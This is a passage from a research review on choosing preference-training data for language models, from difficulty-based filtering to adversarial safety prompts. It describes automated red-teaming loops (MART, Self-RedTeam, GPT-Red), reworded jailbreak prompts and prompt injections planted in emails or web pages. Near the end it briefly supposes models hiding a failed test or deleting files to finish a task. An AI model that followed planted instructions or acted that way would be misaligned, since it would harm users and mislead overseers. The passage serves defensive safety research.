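Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so prompts with low variance can change the model only a little. This is compatible with the argument that near-ties get more weight, because the weight σ(−Δ) applies to one labelled pair, while the bound applies to the average over a prompt's pairs. When answers are about equally good, labels in opposite directions largely cancel out in that average.

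Selection by preference variance favours comparisons that are easy to label, though it is sometimes grouped with methods that favour difficult data. The term (σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ½)² equals ¼ − p(1 − p), where p = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), so it is highest where p(1 − p) is lowest. A reward gap of 0.2 contributes 0.0025 and a gap of 3 contributes 0.205, out of a maximum of 0.25.

In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt and trained on the best against the worst. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations. The half of the prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.6% for a random half and 32.9% for the half with the lowest variance. These win rates are length-controlled, meaning they correct for the judge's preference for long answers. Mistral 7B scored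 3.4 points higher with the high-variance half of these prompts than with a random half. With prompts from UltraFeedback, the advantage over a random half was only 1.3 points for Llama and 0.2 for Mistral.

They also selected the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts and trained on the original labelled pairs. The raw win rate was 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset, and the length-controlled rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5%. The researchers describe these labels as human, but a language model produced them. The experiment also lacks a random 10% for comparison, which matters because in Qi and colleagues' experiments a random 10% of UltraFeedback beat the full set on raw win rate.

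### Discarding the hardest half

Gao and colleagues first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They recorded the training step after which a model reliably ranked each of 300 test pairs correctly, in 10 runs for each of four models. The order in which the models learned the pairs was similar across runs and across models. Recording learning steps for a whole dataset would take a lot of compute, so they used validation loss instead. Average validation loss correlated with the average learning step at about 0.93.

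Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows.

1. Split the dataset in half at random and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the loss −log σ(Δ) on the half it has not seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average each pair's three losses.
4. Train the final model with DPO on the pairs with the lowest losses, from easy to hard.

A pair with Δ = 3 has a loss of 0.05, a near-tie with Δ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.60, and a pair the model ranks wrongly, with Δ = −3, has a loss of 3.05.

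With the same training recipe, all four models (Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) did better when the researchers left out the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, clean dataset or the hardest 50% in UltraFeedback. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

Raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 9 to 16 percentage points higher than with ordinary DPO. Mistral 7B went from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B from 15.5% to 25.3%. The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They also took most of the baseline scores from an earlier paper, so the comparisons with a shared recipe are better evidence that hard pairs hurt performance.

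Other studies that define difficulty differently also support keeping clear pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the difference between the two answers' ratings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each band, and the win rate fell as the difference got smaller. Lin et al., in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered pairs by reward difference and reported improvements in both the reward models and the policies trained with them, which extends the case for clear pairs to full RLHF.

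Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues made the most controlled comparison in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026). They treated one reward model's scores as the truth and defined a pair's difficulty by the gap between the scores of its two responses. Easier pairs gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, especially with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset. The advantage persisted when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates.

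### Hard for the model or hard for the labeller

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "hard" to mean different things. A pair can be hard because a judge sees little difference between the answers, or because the model being trained hasn't learned a difference that a judge finds obvious. Gao and colleagues found that reward margins from both a reward model and GPT-4 overlapped heavily across their easy, medium and difficult pairs. Filtering by margin would therefore keep different data from filtering by validation loss.

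A labeller can easily choose between the two responses to the odd prompt in Das and colleagues' example, but a reward model trained only on the ordinary prompts confidently ranks them the wrong way round, with a validation loss of about 6.9. Selective DPO would probably discard this pair, while selection by implicit gap would put it near the top. An ordinary pair with its label reversed would have the same loss, so validation loss alone can't distinguish a rare but correctly labelled pair from a labelling error.

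A developer can combine the two kinds of gap to separate these cases. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proposes a measure called alignment potential, the distance from the policy's implicit gap to a reward model's gap. This measure favours pairs that are clear to the reward model but not to the policy. If the reward model gives a gap of 3 and the policy only 0.2, the potential is 2.8. If both give 3, or both give 0.2, it is zero. *Less is More* (2025) also combines external and implicit gaps, but selects pairs where the combined margin is large.

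*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that GRPO worked best on the prompts that were hardest for a base model over repeated attempts. This is compatible with the finding by Wibisono and colleagues that GRPO benefits from easy pairs, because a hard prompt can still give easy comparisons. For example, a hard maths problem can produce one correct answer and seven wrong ones, and the correct answer is then easy to rank above the others. Pre-PPO also selects prompts by difficulty, choosing those with low-scoring answers.

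| Measure | What counts as hard | What the developer needs first | What the researchers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or reward margin | A judge scores the two answers almost equally | Scores from the judge | Large margins (Lin et al.; Wibisono and colleagues) |
| Implicit reward gap | A DPO-trained model doesn't favour the labelled winner | Labels and a DPO-trained model | The hardest 10% (Qi and colleagues) |
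| Validation loss | Models trained on other pairs don't favour the labelled winner | Labels and six extra training runs | The easiest 50% of UltraFeedback (Gao and colleagues) |
| Preference variance | The model's answers get similar scores | Several answers per prompt and a reward model | The highest 10% or 50% (Guo and colleagues) |
| Repeated attempts | The base model rarely succeeds | Several attempts and a way to score them | The hardest prompts (*Hard Examples Are All You Need*) |

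However, different definitions of difficulty can't explain the conflict between the two studies that opened this section. Validation loss is −log σ(Δ), so both teams used the same quantity but kept comparisons from opposite ends of its range. They calculated it with different models, but Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different selecting models.

Qi and colleagues included Selective DPO as a baseline, and it performed worse than their method on all four datasets. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, far below the share recommended by Gao and colleagues, who had warned that keeping too few leaves only the simplest examples. They also describe the baseline as involving policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the published method.

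### Wrong labels

Discarding hard pairs could help because many of them may have wrong labels, even if difficulty itself does no harm. Gao and colleagues tested this explanation on Mistral 7B by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so the researchers concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

The test shows only that the labels weren't mostly backwards. If 20% of them were wrong, reversing them all would make 80% wrong. If the pairs were near-ties and 45% of the labels were wrong, reversing them would make 55% wrong, and training would go badly with either set of labels.

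A more selective correction also did little. Using a separate reward model to choose which labels to reverse raised Mistral's raw win rate only from 12.5% to 13.1%, and Llama's from 15.5% to 15.9%. This is better evidence against label noise, though its strength depends on the reward model's accuracy on the hardest pairs.

The researchers' examples suggest that noise matters among the hardest pairs, which they describe as probably mislabelled, or unusual in style, or conceptually complex. In one pair, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short text. The rejected answer only adds the punctuation, while the "preferred" answer also rambles about the scenery. Pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to decline, were correctly labelled but needed long arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino. A developer could therefore check the labels of the hardest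 few per cent before deciding what to do with the rest.

### Model size

Gao and colleagues prefer the explanation that hard pairs exceed a model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, sorted from easy to hard, and estimated where performance peaked over ten runs each. Performance peaked with the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs help small models most, which supports this explanation.

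If the trend continued, a much larger model could learn from nearly every pair. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish that the trend would continue, and the researchers also found each peak by fitting a curve to scores from a reward model.

The capacity explanation also fits poorly with the results of Qi and colleagues. Their smallest model, the 2-billion-parameter reward model, scored between 1.3 and 4.0 points higher when trained on the hardest tenth of the data than when trained on a random selection. Ranking two finished answers may need less capacity than learning to write the better one. If so, a developer might keep hard pairs for the reward model and leave them out of DPO, but none of these studies tested that combination.

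### The training objective

DPO may also handle near-ties badly, because its loss depends only on the implicit gap between the two answers. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −50, and training moves the preferred one to −55 and the rejected one to −60. With β = 0.1, the implicit gap rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss improves, but the preferred answer becomes about 150 times less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Similar answers are especially prone to it because they share much of their text, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

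SFT avoids the problem by directly raising the probability of the preferred answer. Pang and colleagues use it in MixDPO, which trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then with SFT on the preferred answers from the other 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback. They report better results than DPO alone on three chat benchmarks, with the largest gains in length-controlled win rate.

This makes use of the answers in hard pairs more than the comparisons between them. SFT trains only on the preferred answer, and when two answers are nearly equal, imitating either should help about as much. A developer who plans to use near-ties this way doesn't need to pay for labels on them.

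The training objective can't account for the whole disagreement either. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs were better for reward models as well as for DPO, and reward models have no likelihoods to displace. The starting model may matter too. Qi and colleagues began DPO from Tülu 3's SFT model, which was trained on a broad mix of tasks, whereas Gao and colleagues used models fine-tuned on a single set of chat conversations. Nobody has yet compared these starting models under the same selection rule.

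### Skills and behaviour outside the chat tests

Most of these results come from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which measure general helpfulness, or from RewardBench, which measures how accurately a reward model ranks answers. They show little about how selection affects anything else. The few other scores are less encouraging.

Selecting by difficulty also changes the mix of tasks. Compared with ordinary DPO, Selective DPO lowered all four models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths. Mistral's score fell from 30.4 to 14.5, partly because the model gave correct answers in the wrong format and partly because many of the discarded pairs involved maths. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6. Keeping only the hardest pairs also hurt reasoning. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, it lowered the reward model's accuracy on reasoning in all four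 cases compared with the full dataset, and on Skywork accuracy dropped from 83.5% to 61.4%. A developer who filters by difficulty can limit this loss by setting a minimum number of pairs for each kind of task.

The evidence about alignment is only indirect. The same reward models ranked safety pairs 1.4 to 4.3 points more accurately after training on the hardest tenth than on the full set, but the researchers didn't test whether the policies refused harmful requests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Selective DPO scored 1.2 to 2.3 points below ordinary DPO for three models and 2.9 points above it for Qwen. None of these experiments tested how the models behaved with tools or in honeypot evaluations.

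## Choosing adversarial safety prompts

An adversarial prompt, unlike a difficult comparison, often has an obvious right answer that the model still fails to give. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a safety dataset of plain harmful requests and versions reworded to get past a model's safeguards. Because the right answer doesn't change with the wording, the reworded versions reuse the refusals written for the plain ones. The hard part is finding prompts on which the model fails.

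Plain harmful requests expose few failures in a model that already has some safety training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model of this kind. It gave harmful answers to 2.2% of plain harmful requests in one test and to 74.2% of adversarial ones in another. Under GRPO, a model learns little from prompts it always handles well, because no answer beats the group's average. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a one-sentence refusal also supports choosing prompts that the model currently gets wrong.

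As a model improves, it fails on different prompts, so a fixed set of attacks loses its value. The strongest form of adversarial prompt selection is to keep searching for prompts that defeat the current version of the model.

### MART's loop of attack and retraining

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) automated this search at Meta. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,900 general examples and used it as the starting point for both an attacking model and a target model. The attacker's first examples were about 1,700 adversarial prompts written by people. Each round had four steps.

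1. The attacker writes new prompts modelled on earlier successful ones.
2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models score the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker. Answers that score well on both measures become SFT data for the target.

The table shows how often the target gave unsafe answers, according to the safety reward model.

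| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people for MART | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker kept up with the target in the second round and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round, when so few attacks worked that there was hardly enough data for another. They suggest that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop. On their own test, helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first round and the last, but they barely changed on AlpacaEval.

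The safety reward model was also used to select the training data, so its ratings probably overstate the improvement. Human raters found that unsafe answers to the first set of prompts fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about half, whereas the reward model had measured a reduction of 85%.

MART also trained the target on its failures less directly than the loop suggests. In the middle rounds, the target gave one answer to each prompt, and if that answer was unsafe, there was no safe answer to train on. The target therefore learned from attacks it had already withstood, and its failures were used only to guide the attacker's next prompts. In the first round the researchers added answers written under a safety instruction, and in the last they sampled several answers per prompt, which let the target train on some prompts it had failed.

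### Harmful or harmless, plain or adversarial

MART's prompts were nearly all attacks. The dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* includes both harmful and harmless prompts, and some of each are adversarial. It has 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 50,050 plain harmless prompts that resemble them, 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts, and 78,706 adversarial harmless prompts, which look like attacks but contain no harmful request.

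The researchers combined 50,000 prompts of each type with about 300,000 general examples from which they removed refusals, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the mix with SFT. They then repeated the training without parts of the safety data. The last column of the table uses attacks from a separate public collection, and the two adversarial columns before it use held-out prompts from the dataset.

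| Safety data | Plain harmful answered | Plain harmless refused | Adversarial harmful answered | Adversarial harmless refused | Other attacks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 6.4% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
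| Both adversarial parts | 20.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |

Training on plain harmful prompts alone did little against attacks. More surprisingly, a model trained only on adversarial prompts resisted 97.5% of the dataset's attacks but still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. A developer who devotes all the safety prompts to attacks could therefore end up with a model that fails on direct requests.

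Without the harmless parts of the dataset, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks. It was also weaker against attacks from outside the dataset, answering 44.3% of them when trained on adversarial harmful prompts alone, compared with 16.0% when training also included harmless lookalikes. The style of the dataset's attacks had probably become a refusal trigger of the kind Xue and colleagues describe, and harmless prompts in the same style probably kept the model from associating that style with refusal.

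Resisting attacks also took much more data than refusing direct requests. Bianchi and colleagues got most of their improvement from 500 to 1,000 safety examples. Here, 2,000 examples helped considerably, but getting satisfactory responses to more than 95% of the safety tests took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples.

### Attackers that learn during training

More recent methods update the attacker and the defender continuously. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam uses reinforcement learning to train one model to play both roles. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless prompt as the attacker, then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. A separate judge model penalises the defender for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests.

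Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. The defender can therefore always get at least zero by refusing, and if any prompt led to a lower score, the attacker would switch to it. The result is only as good as the reward model's safety scores, and actual training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

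Self-play, which trains the model against a moving attacker, did better than training on a fixed set of attacks on most tests. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rate on WildTeaming's adversarial prompts fell from 74.2% to 50.5% with fixed attacks and to 37.2% with self-play, when both runs included some ordinary SFT. This test favours both methods because the attacker's starting prompts also came from WildTeaming's dataset. On attacks from the separate public collection, the success rates were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Self-play lowered the share of harmless lookalikes that the model answered from 99.2% to 96.9%.

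Training the defender alongside the attacker can keep the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its prompts used the same tactic, whereas under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that joint training with GRPO tended to make attacks less diverse, which may leave the defender vulnerable to new ones. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the judge, so that its standards can change with the attacks.

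In the largest published example, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model with about as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacking model mainly produces prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The researchers used these attacks as prompts in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. They argue that fixed sets of attacks are too small, so models overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

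The right behaviour is again clearly to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. The defender earns its reward only if it does both, so it can't succeed by abandoning the task. In a controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model, defenders became more robust on held-out tests when the attacker trained alongside them than when it stayed fixed.

### Staged-Competence and the order of training

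A developer can also try to make better use of the safety pairs it already has. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, propose Staged-Competence, which reorders a given set of pairs for DPO but doesn't choose new prompts or look for attacks.

To measure difficulty, the untrained model first answers each prompt. A small encoder turns this answer, the pair's safe answer and its unsafe answer into embeddings, and the score is

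m = cos(model's answer, safe answer) − cos(model's answer, unsafe answer)

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, m is 0.5 and the pair is easy, because the model already answers much as it should. If they are 0.3 and 0.7, m is −0.4 and the pair is hard.

Training follows this schedule:

1. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal stages.
2. Begin each stage with its easiest pairs and gradually admit the rest. The share admitted is c = √((1 − c₀²)t/T + c₀²), where t/T is the fraction of the stage completed and c₀ is 0.01. A quarter of the way through, half of the stage's pairs are available.
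3. After each stage, use the newly trained model as the frozen reference model for the next.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safeguards other developers had removed. They trained each model on about 7,400 preference pairs using DPO with LoRA and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI) and how often five attacks succeeded.

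| Model | Harmful answers: before training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Attack success: standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 8.8% |
| Average | 84.9% | 23.5% | 9.9% | 37.4% | 20.9% |

On average, harmful answers fell by 13.6 percentage points and attack success by 16.5 compared with standard DPO. Qwen accounts for about 60% of the drop in harmful answers. False refusals stayed close to zero, and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

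Simply sorting the pairs from easy to hard reduced harmful answers by about 4 points. Admitting pairs gradually in a single stage gave a 9.7-point reduction. The gradual schedule also draws easy pairs more often, because they are available for longer. With this formula, about three-quarters of the draws in a stage come from its easier half, and the very hardest pairs hardly appear. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving hard pairs less weight, which Selective DPO takes further by discarding them.

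The improvement extended to kinds of harm that were rare in training. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of training but 39% of the evaluation. In these categories, harmful answers fell from 29.7% with standard DPO to 7.5%, compared with a fall from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of training prompts, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Rare and common categories both improved by about three-quarters, although Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rare ones improved more in percentage points. The rare categories remained less safe, so a better training order didn't remove the need to cover them well in the training prompts.

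These models had to relearn refusal from almost nothing, which left a lot of room for improvement. When Kumar and colleagues used the original releases with their safeguards intact, standard DPO already gave harmful answer rates between 0% and 6.7%. Staged-Competence improved on this most by lowering a rate from 6.7% to 3.8%, in a single run. They tested these models on the three sets of harmful requests but not on the five attacks.

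### Mislabelled safety pairs

Before training, Kumar and colleagues audited two widely used sources of safety preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer safe or unsafe, then kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer unsafe | Rejected answer safe | Pairs kept |
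|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 | 82.2% | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| HH, single-turn | 49,388 | 6.6% | 87.2% | 8.0% |

Kumar and colleagues' figures imply that an unsafe answer beat a safe one in only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 1.8% of HH pairs, which doesn't support their description of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as effectively inverted. In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs both answers were unsafe and the label marked the less harmful one, while in most HH pairs both were safe and the label mainly reflected helpfulness.

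Such labels can be accurate but still unsuitable for teaching refusal, because DPO on two harmful answers trains the model to prefer one of them. A reward model could still learn from the comparison that less harm is better. A developer buying labels for adversarial prompts should therefore check that at least one answer to each prompt is acceptable, or have somebody write one. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 model responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it passed an unsafe answer as safe.

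### New attacks and other kinds of misbehaviour

Robustness extends to some attacks left out of training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In a separate held-out exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, and none of the human-written attacks from a 2025 competition did. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial prompts. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on requests for harmful content.

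Self-RedTeam was also weak against multi-turn attacks. Two automated single-turn attacks succeeded about 11% of the time against its 14-billion-parameter model, down from 22% and 17%, but a multi-turn attack still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The safety gains transferred to both kinds of attack, but a developer could not rely on them to stop multi-turn attacks.

Results differ on whether training needs to include attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that a defence trained only on plain harmful prompts rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% after training on three families of harmful prompts. In WildTeaming's experiment, a model trained on plain prompts still answered more than half of the adversarial ones. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* rescales some of the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words it draws on, so its result may be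 weak evidence of how SFT or RLHF would work with the same prompts.

Later training can undo part of the gain. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that Tülu 3's resistance to attacks was highest after SFT and fell after DPO and reinforcement learning, as did its ordinary safety scores. It also found that safety-focused reinforcement learning helped much more in some categories of harm than in others.

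None of these experiments tested whether a model reports its own mistakes honestly or stays within its permissions when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Resisting prompt injections is a form of restraint that matters a great deal for agents, but in several of GPT-Red's published examples, GPT-5.6 identifies the planted text as malicious in its reasoning before ignoring it. A model could become very good at spotting such text without becoming less likely to hide a failed test or delete a file to finish a task, because the input in those cases contains nothing suspicious.

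The same kind of loop could search for these failures directly by rewarding an attacker whenever the target gives a false report or takes an unauthorised action. The judge would need evidence of what happened and what the user had allowed. Judging this is harder than recognising a harmful request, so the developer would lose much of the saving in effort that comes from prompts with obvious right answers.

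## Direct comparisons of selection methods at equal budget

Most of the experiments so far each tested one selection rule, with different pools and models, so their scores don't show which rule is best. A direct comparison uses each rule to select the same number of examples from the same pool, then trains the same model on each selection. The usual baseline is random selection, which takes almost no compute. It roughly reproduces the mix of the pool, so it is a strong baseline when the pool is good but a weak one when most of the pool is redundant.

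### Random selection and difficulty scores

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared random selection with selection by five measures of difficulty, such as how low a probability a model assigns to an example and how little confidence it has in the right answer during training. They used SFT to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on between 1% and 75% of the examples in three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was competitive at every subset size and often the best. The most effective difficulty measure varied by dataset.

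The researchers suspected that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the data. To test this, they sorted each dataset into clusters and measured how much each selection's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random selections were always closest to the full dataset. Models trained on selections that differed more tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Selection size may explain part of the correlation, because larger selections both resemble the full dataset more closely and produce better models.

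They then selected for coverage alone, by making as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On Tülu 3's SFT data, which mixes many kinds of task, it beat every other method, including random selection, when the selection was small. A small random draw covers a single task well but can miss parts of an uneven mixture.

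In this analysis, coverage means that the selected prompts resemble the pool, which would not ensure that a rare case such as the odd prompt in Das and colleagues' example is included.

Other SFT comparisons have found rules that beat random selection. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that choosing examples using samples from the target tasks beat a balanced random draw, most clearly when the selection was a small part of the pool. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared selections of 100,000 examples with the same shares of maths, code and science, and found that the diverse ones did better after reinforcement learning. The ranking can also depend on the test. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), one rule for choosing 10% of the data beat another on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on BIG-Bench Hard.

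### Active selection with stronger judges

Active selection has a mixed record in preference training. APO and the rule proposed by Zhao and Jun beat random selection on small models, but Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from a different rule. Across their 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs for each method, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

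Random selection won all six comparisons in which a GPT-5 model supplied the labels. With GPT-5 as the judge, random selection gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 a win rate of 54.7% against the model's own SFT version. Active selection gave 49.0%, which is no improvement. In the three GPT-5 comparisons that used harmlessness data, active selection scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher on general benchmarks.

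The win rates from weaker judges need particular caution. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model ended up giving empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which two answers to label for a fixed set of prompts. Thirty open models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, and a set of small networks predicted each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picked two answers for a language model to judge, and the networks learned from its judgment. The researchers used the labeled pairs to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points.

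| Rule for choosing two answers | DPO: average of four tests | Reward model: RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible reward gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for DPO or 2 points for the reward model. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than random selection for DPO and no better for the reward model. Choosing pairs of answers with a large expected gap was better than random for both. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat 60,000 random ones. Wibisono and colleagues also found that clear comparisons make better training data.

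Much of the "one good, one bad" rule's advantage with DPO came from AlpacaEval 2, where it gained 25.9 points and random selection gained 7.7. On the other three tests, which cover maths, precise instructions and truthfulness, its average lead over random selection was 4.7 points. Random selection did much better with two other preference-training methods, but only with large datasets. The savings are only in labels, because the developer still has to generate 30 answers for every prompt.

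### DOG-DPO

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gains over random selection in safety training. The study combined five public safety datasets into a pool of 259,000 preference pairs, and its main experiments trained models with DPO on 30,000 of them (11.6%). One dataset supplies half the pool, while another, about resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), supplies only 6,410 pairs. A random draw of 30,000 would include about 740 of those.

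The method tries to cover the different ways in which a better answer can differ from a worse one.

1. Take the model's internal representation of the preferred answer and subtract that of the rejected one. The resulting list of numbers, z, plays the same role as z in Das and colleagues' example.
2. Find the 50 directions along which z varies most in the largest dataset. For each of the other datasets, add the main directions that these 50 leave out.
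3. Describe each pair by the square of its extent along each direction. In the directions specific to one dataset, give less weight to pairs that are unusual for that dataset.
4. Add pairs one at a time, choosing those that are strong and unlike the pairs already selected.

The last step uses a determinant, which measures the volume that the selected pairs span. For two pairs with strengths q₁ and q₂ and similarity K, between 0 and 1, it is

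q₁²q₂²(1 − K²)

Suppose the first pair has strength 1. Adding a near-duplicate with strength 2 and similarity 0.99 gives a volume of 0.08, while adding a pair with strength 1 and similarity 0.1 gives 0.99. The rule picks the weaker pair because it is less similar to the first. The full method gives 90% of the weight to the gain in the logarithm of the volume and 10% to the pair's strength. Selecting by strength alone raised the success rate of one automated attack from 2.9% to 21.4%.

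Squaring removes the sign, so along the 50 shared directions this geometry can't distinguish a pair from the same pair with its label reversed. It also gives unusual pairs less weight, which could disadvantage rare but important cases.

The table shows the results for 30,000 pairs. Robustness is the share of attacks that failed, averaged over four tests. Utility is the average of the scores on a truthfulness test and a toxicity test.

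| Selection method | Llama 3.2 3B: robustness | Utility | Gemma 3 1B: robustness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 74.6 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 41.0 |
| Random | 81.1 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 43.5 |
| Clustering | 89.8 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 48.7 |
| Language-model judge | 82.9 | 54.6 | 67.7 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 96.0 | 55.9 | 71.7 | 46.0 |
| Difficulty filter (Selective DPO) | 91.6 | 56.3 | 78.9 | 56.3 |
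| DOG-DPO | 96.6 | 57.6 | 77.3 | 47.1 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7 | 60.3 | 74.4 | 45.9 |

DOG-DPO beat random selection by 15 points on Llama and 8 on Gemma. The Llama lead is about as large as the gain from doing DPO on the whole pool instead of a random sample. It doesn't come from refusing more harmless prompts, since the Llama model refused 15.7% of those in XSTest after DOG-DPO and 16.0% after random selection. Some of the gain may come from drawing more evenly on the five datasets. The researchers could have tested this by randomly drawing an equal number of examples from each dataset, but they didn't.

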